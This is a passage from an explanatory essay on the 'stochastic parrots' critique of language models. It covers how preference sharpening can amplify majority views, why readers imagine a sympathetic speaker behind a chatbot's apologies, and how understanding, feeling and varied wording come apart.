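Asking the same models for several answers at once made their writing more varied. This didn't change their weights, so whatever understanding the models had, they also had when their writing was repetitive.

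The critique's argument about data is more useful here than its argument about meaning. If web text over-represents certain people, sharpening will make the imbalance worse. Suppose 70% of the relevant text takes one view and 30% takes another, and raters consider both equally good but slightly prefer familiar wording. With the power of 2.14 from the earlier three-phrasing example, the minority view would fall from 30% of answers to about 14%. Bender and colleagues predicted that models would amplify the biases in their data, and this is one way it could happen. However, none of the studies of lost variety established whose opinions disappeared.

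### The speaker that readers supply

The argument about readers has held up best. People rate an identical message as more empathic when they think a person wrote it, so the difference must come from what they believe about the writer. Bender and colleagues described much the same effect, and it applies directly to a chatbot's "I'm so sorry", which encourages the reader to imagine someone who is sorry.

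A greetings card can express sympathy in mass-produced words too, but a friend chose and signed it, and the friend's intention gives the words their force. A chatbot's developer also has intentions, and may have trained the model to comfort people, but nobody at the company knows that this reader's father has died. Bender and colleagues propose testing whether the system, or the organisation that runs it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces, but it is hard to say who would be accountable for the truth of "I'm so sorry".

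"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" concludes that "applications that aim to believably mimic humans bring risk of extreme harms". A formulaic style could reduce this risk a little, because it reminds readers that they are talking to a machine. More varied and personal answers would remove that reminder, so a developer who fixes the repetition has more reason to make clear that a machine is replying.

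But the argument about readers doesn't prove that a chatbot has no aims or understanding. People imagine a speaker when they read a friend's letter too, and they are right to. Calling the speaker an illusion in a chatbot's case requires separate evidence about the model itself. Many people also value replies they know came from AI, so not all of the appeal depends on mistaking the source.

### Understanding, feeling and variety

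The slogan runs together whether a model understands, whether it feels and whether its prose is varied. Ordinary examples show that these can come apart:

| Who or what produces the words | Understands them | Feels the emotion they express | Varies the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that picks dictionary words at random | No | No | Yes |
| A widower answering fifty letters of condolence | Yes | Yes | No |
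| A clerk who sends every applicant the same regrets | Yes | Probably not | No |
| An actor who improvises a grieving character every night | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |

The random program shows why varied wording is no sign of understanding, and the widower shows why repetition is no sign of its absence.

Whether a model understands depends partly on the definition. If understanding means using concepts in the right relations to solve new problems, the proofs and the internal representations are strong evidence that current models have some of it. If it requires communicative intent, correct answers alone won't satisfy a critic, who would also need evidence of what the model was trying to achieve by giving them. Understanding may also vary by subject, since a model can learn what a program does by running it but can learn what grief is only by reading about it.

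Neither answer settles whether a model feels anything. Proving the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't show that a model can feel regret, and researchers who have found representations of emotion inside Claude don't take them as evidence of experience. More natural wording wouldn't help answer the question either. If a model did regret cancelling dinner with Sam, preference training would still shape its choice of words, and the apology might be exactly the same.
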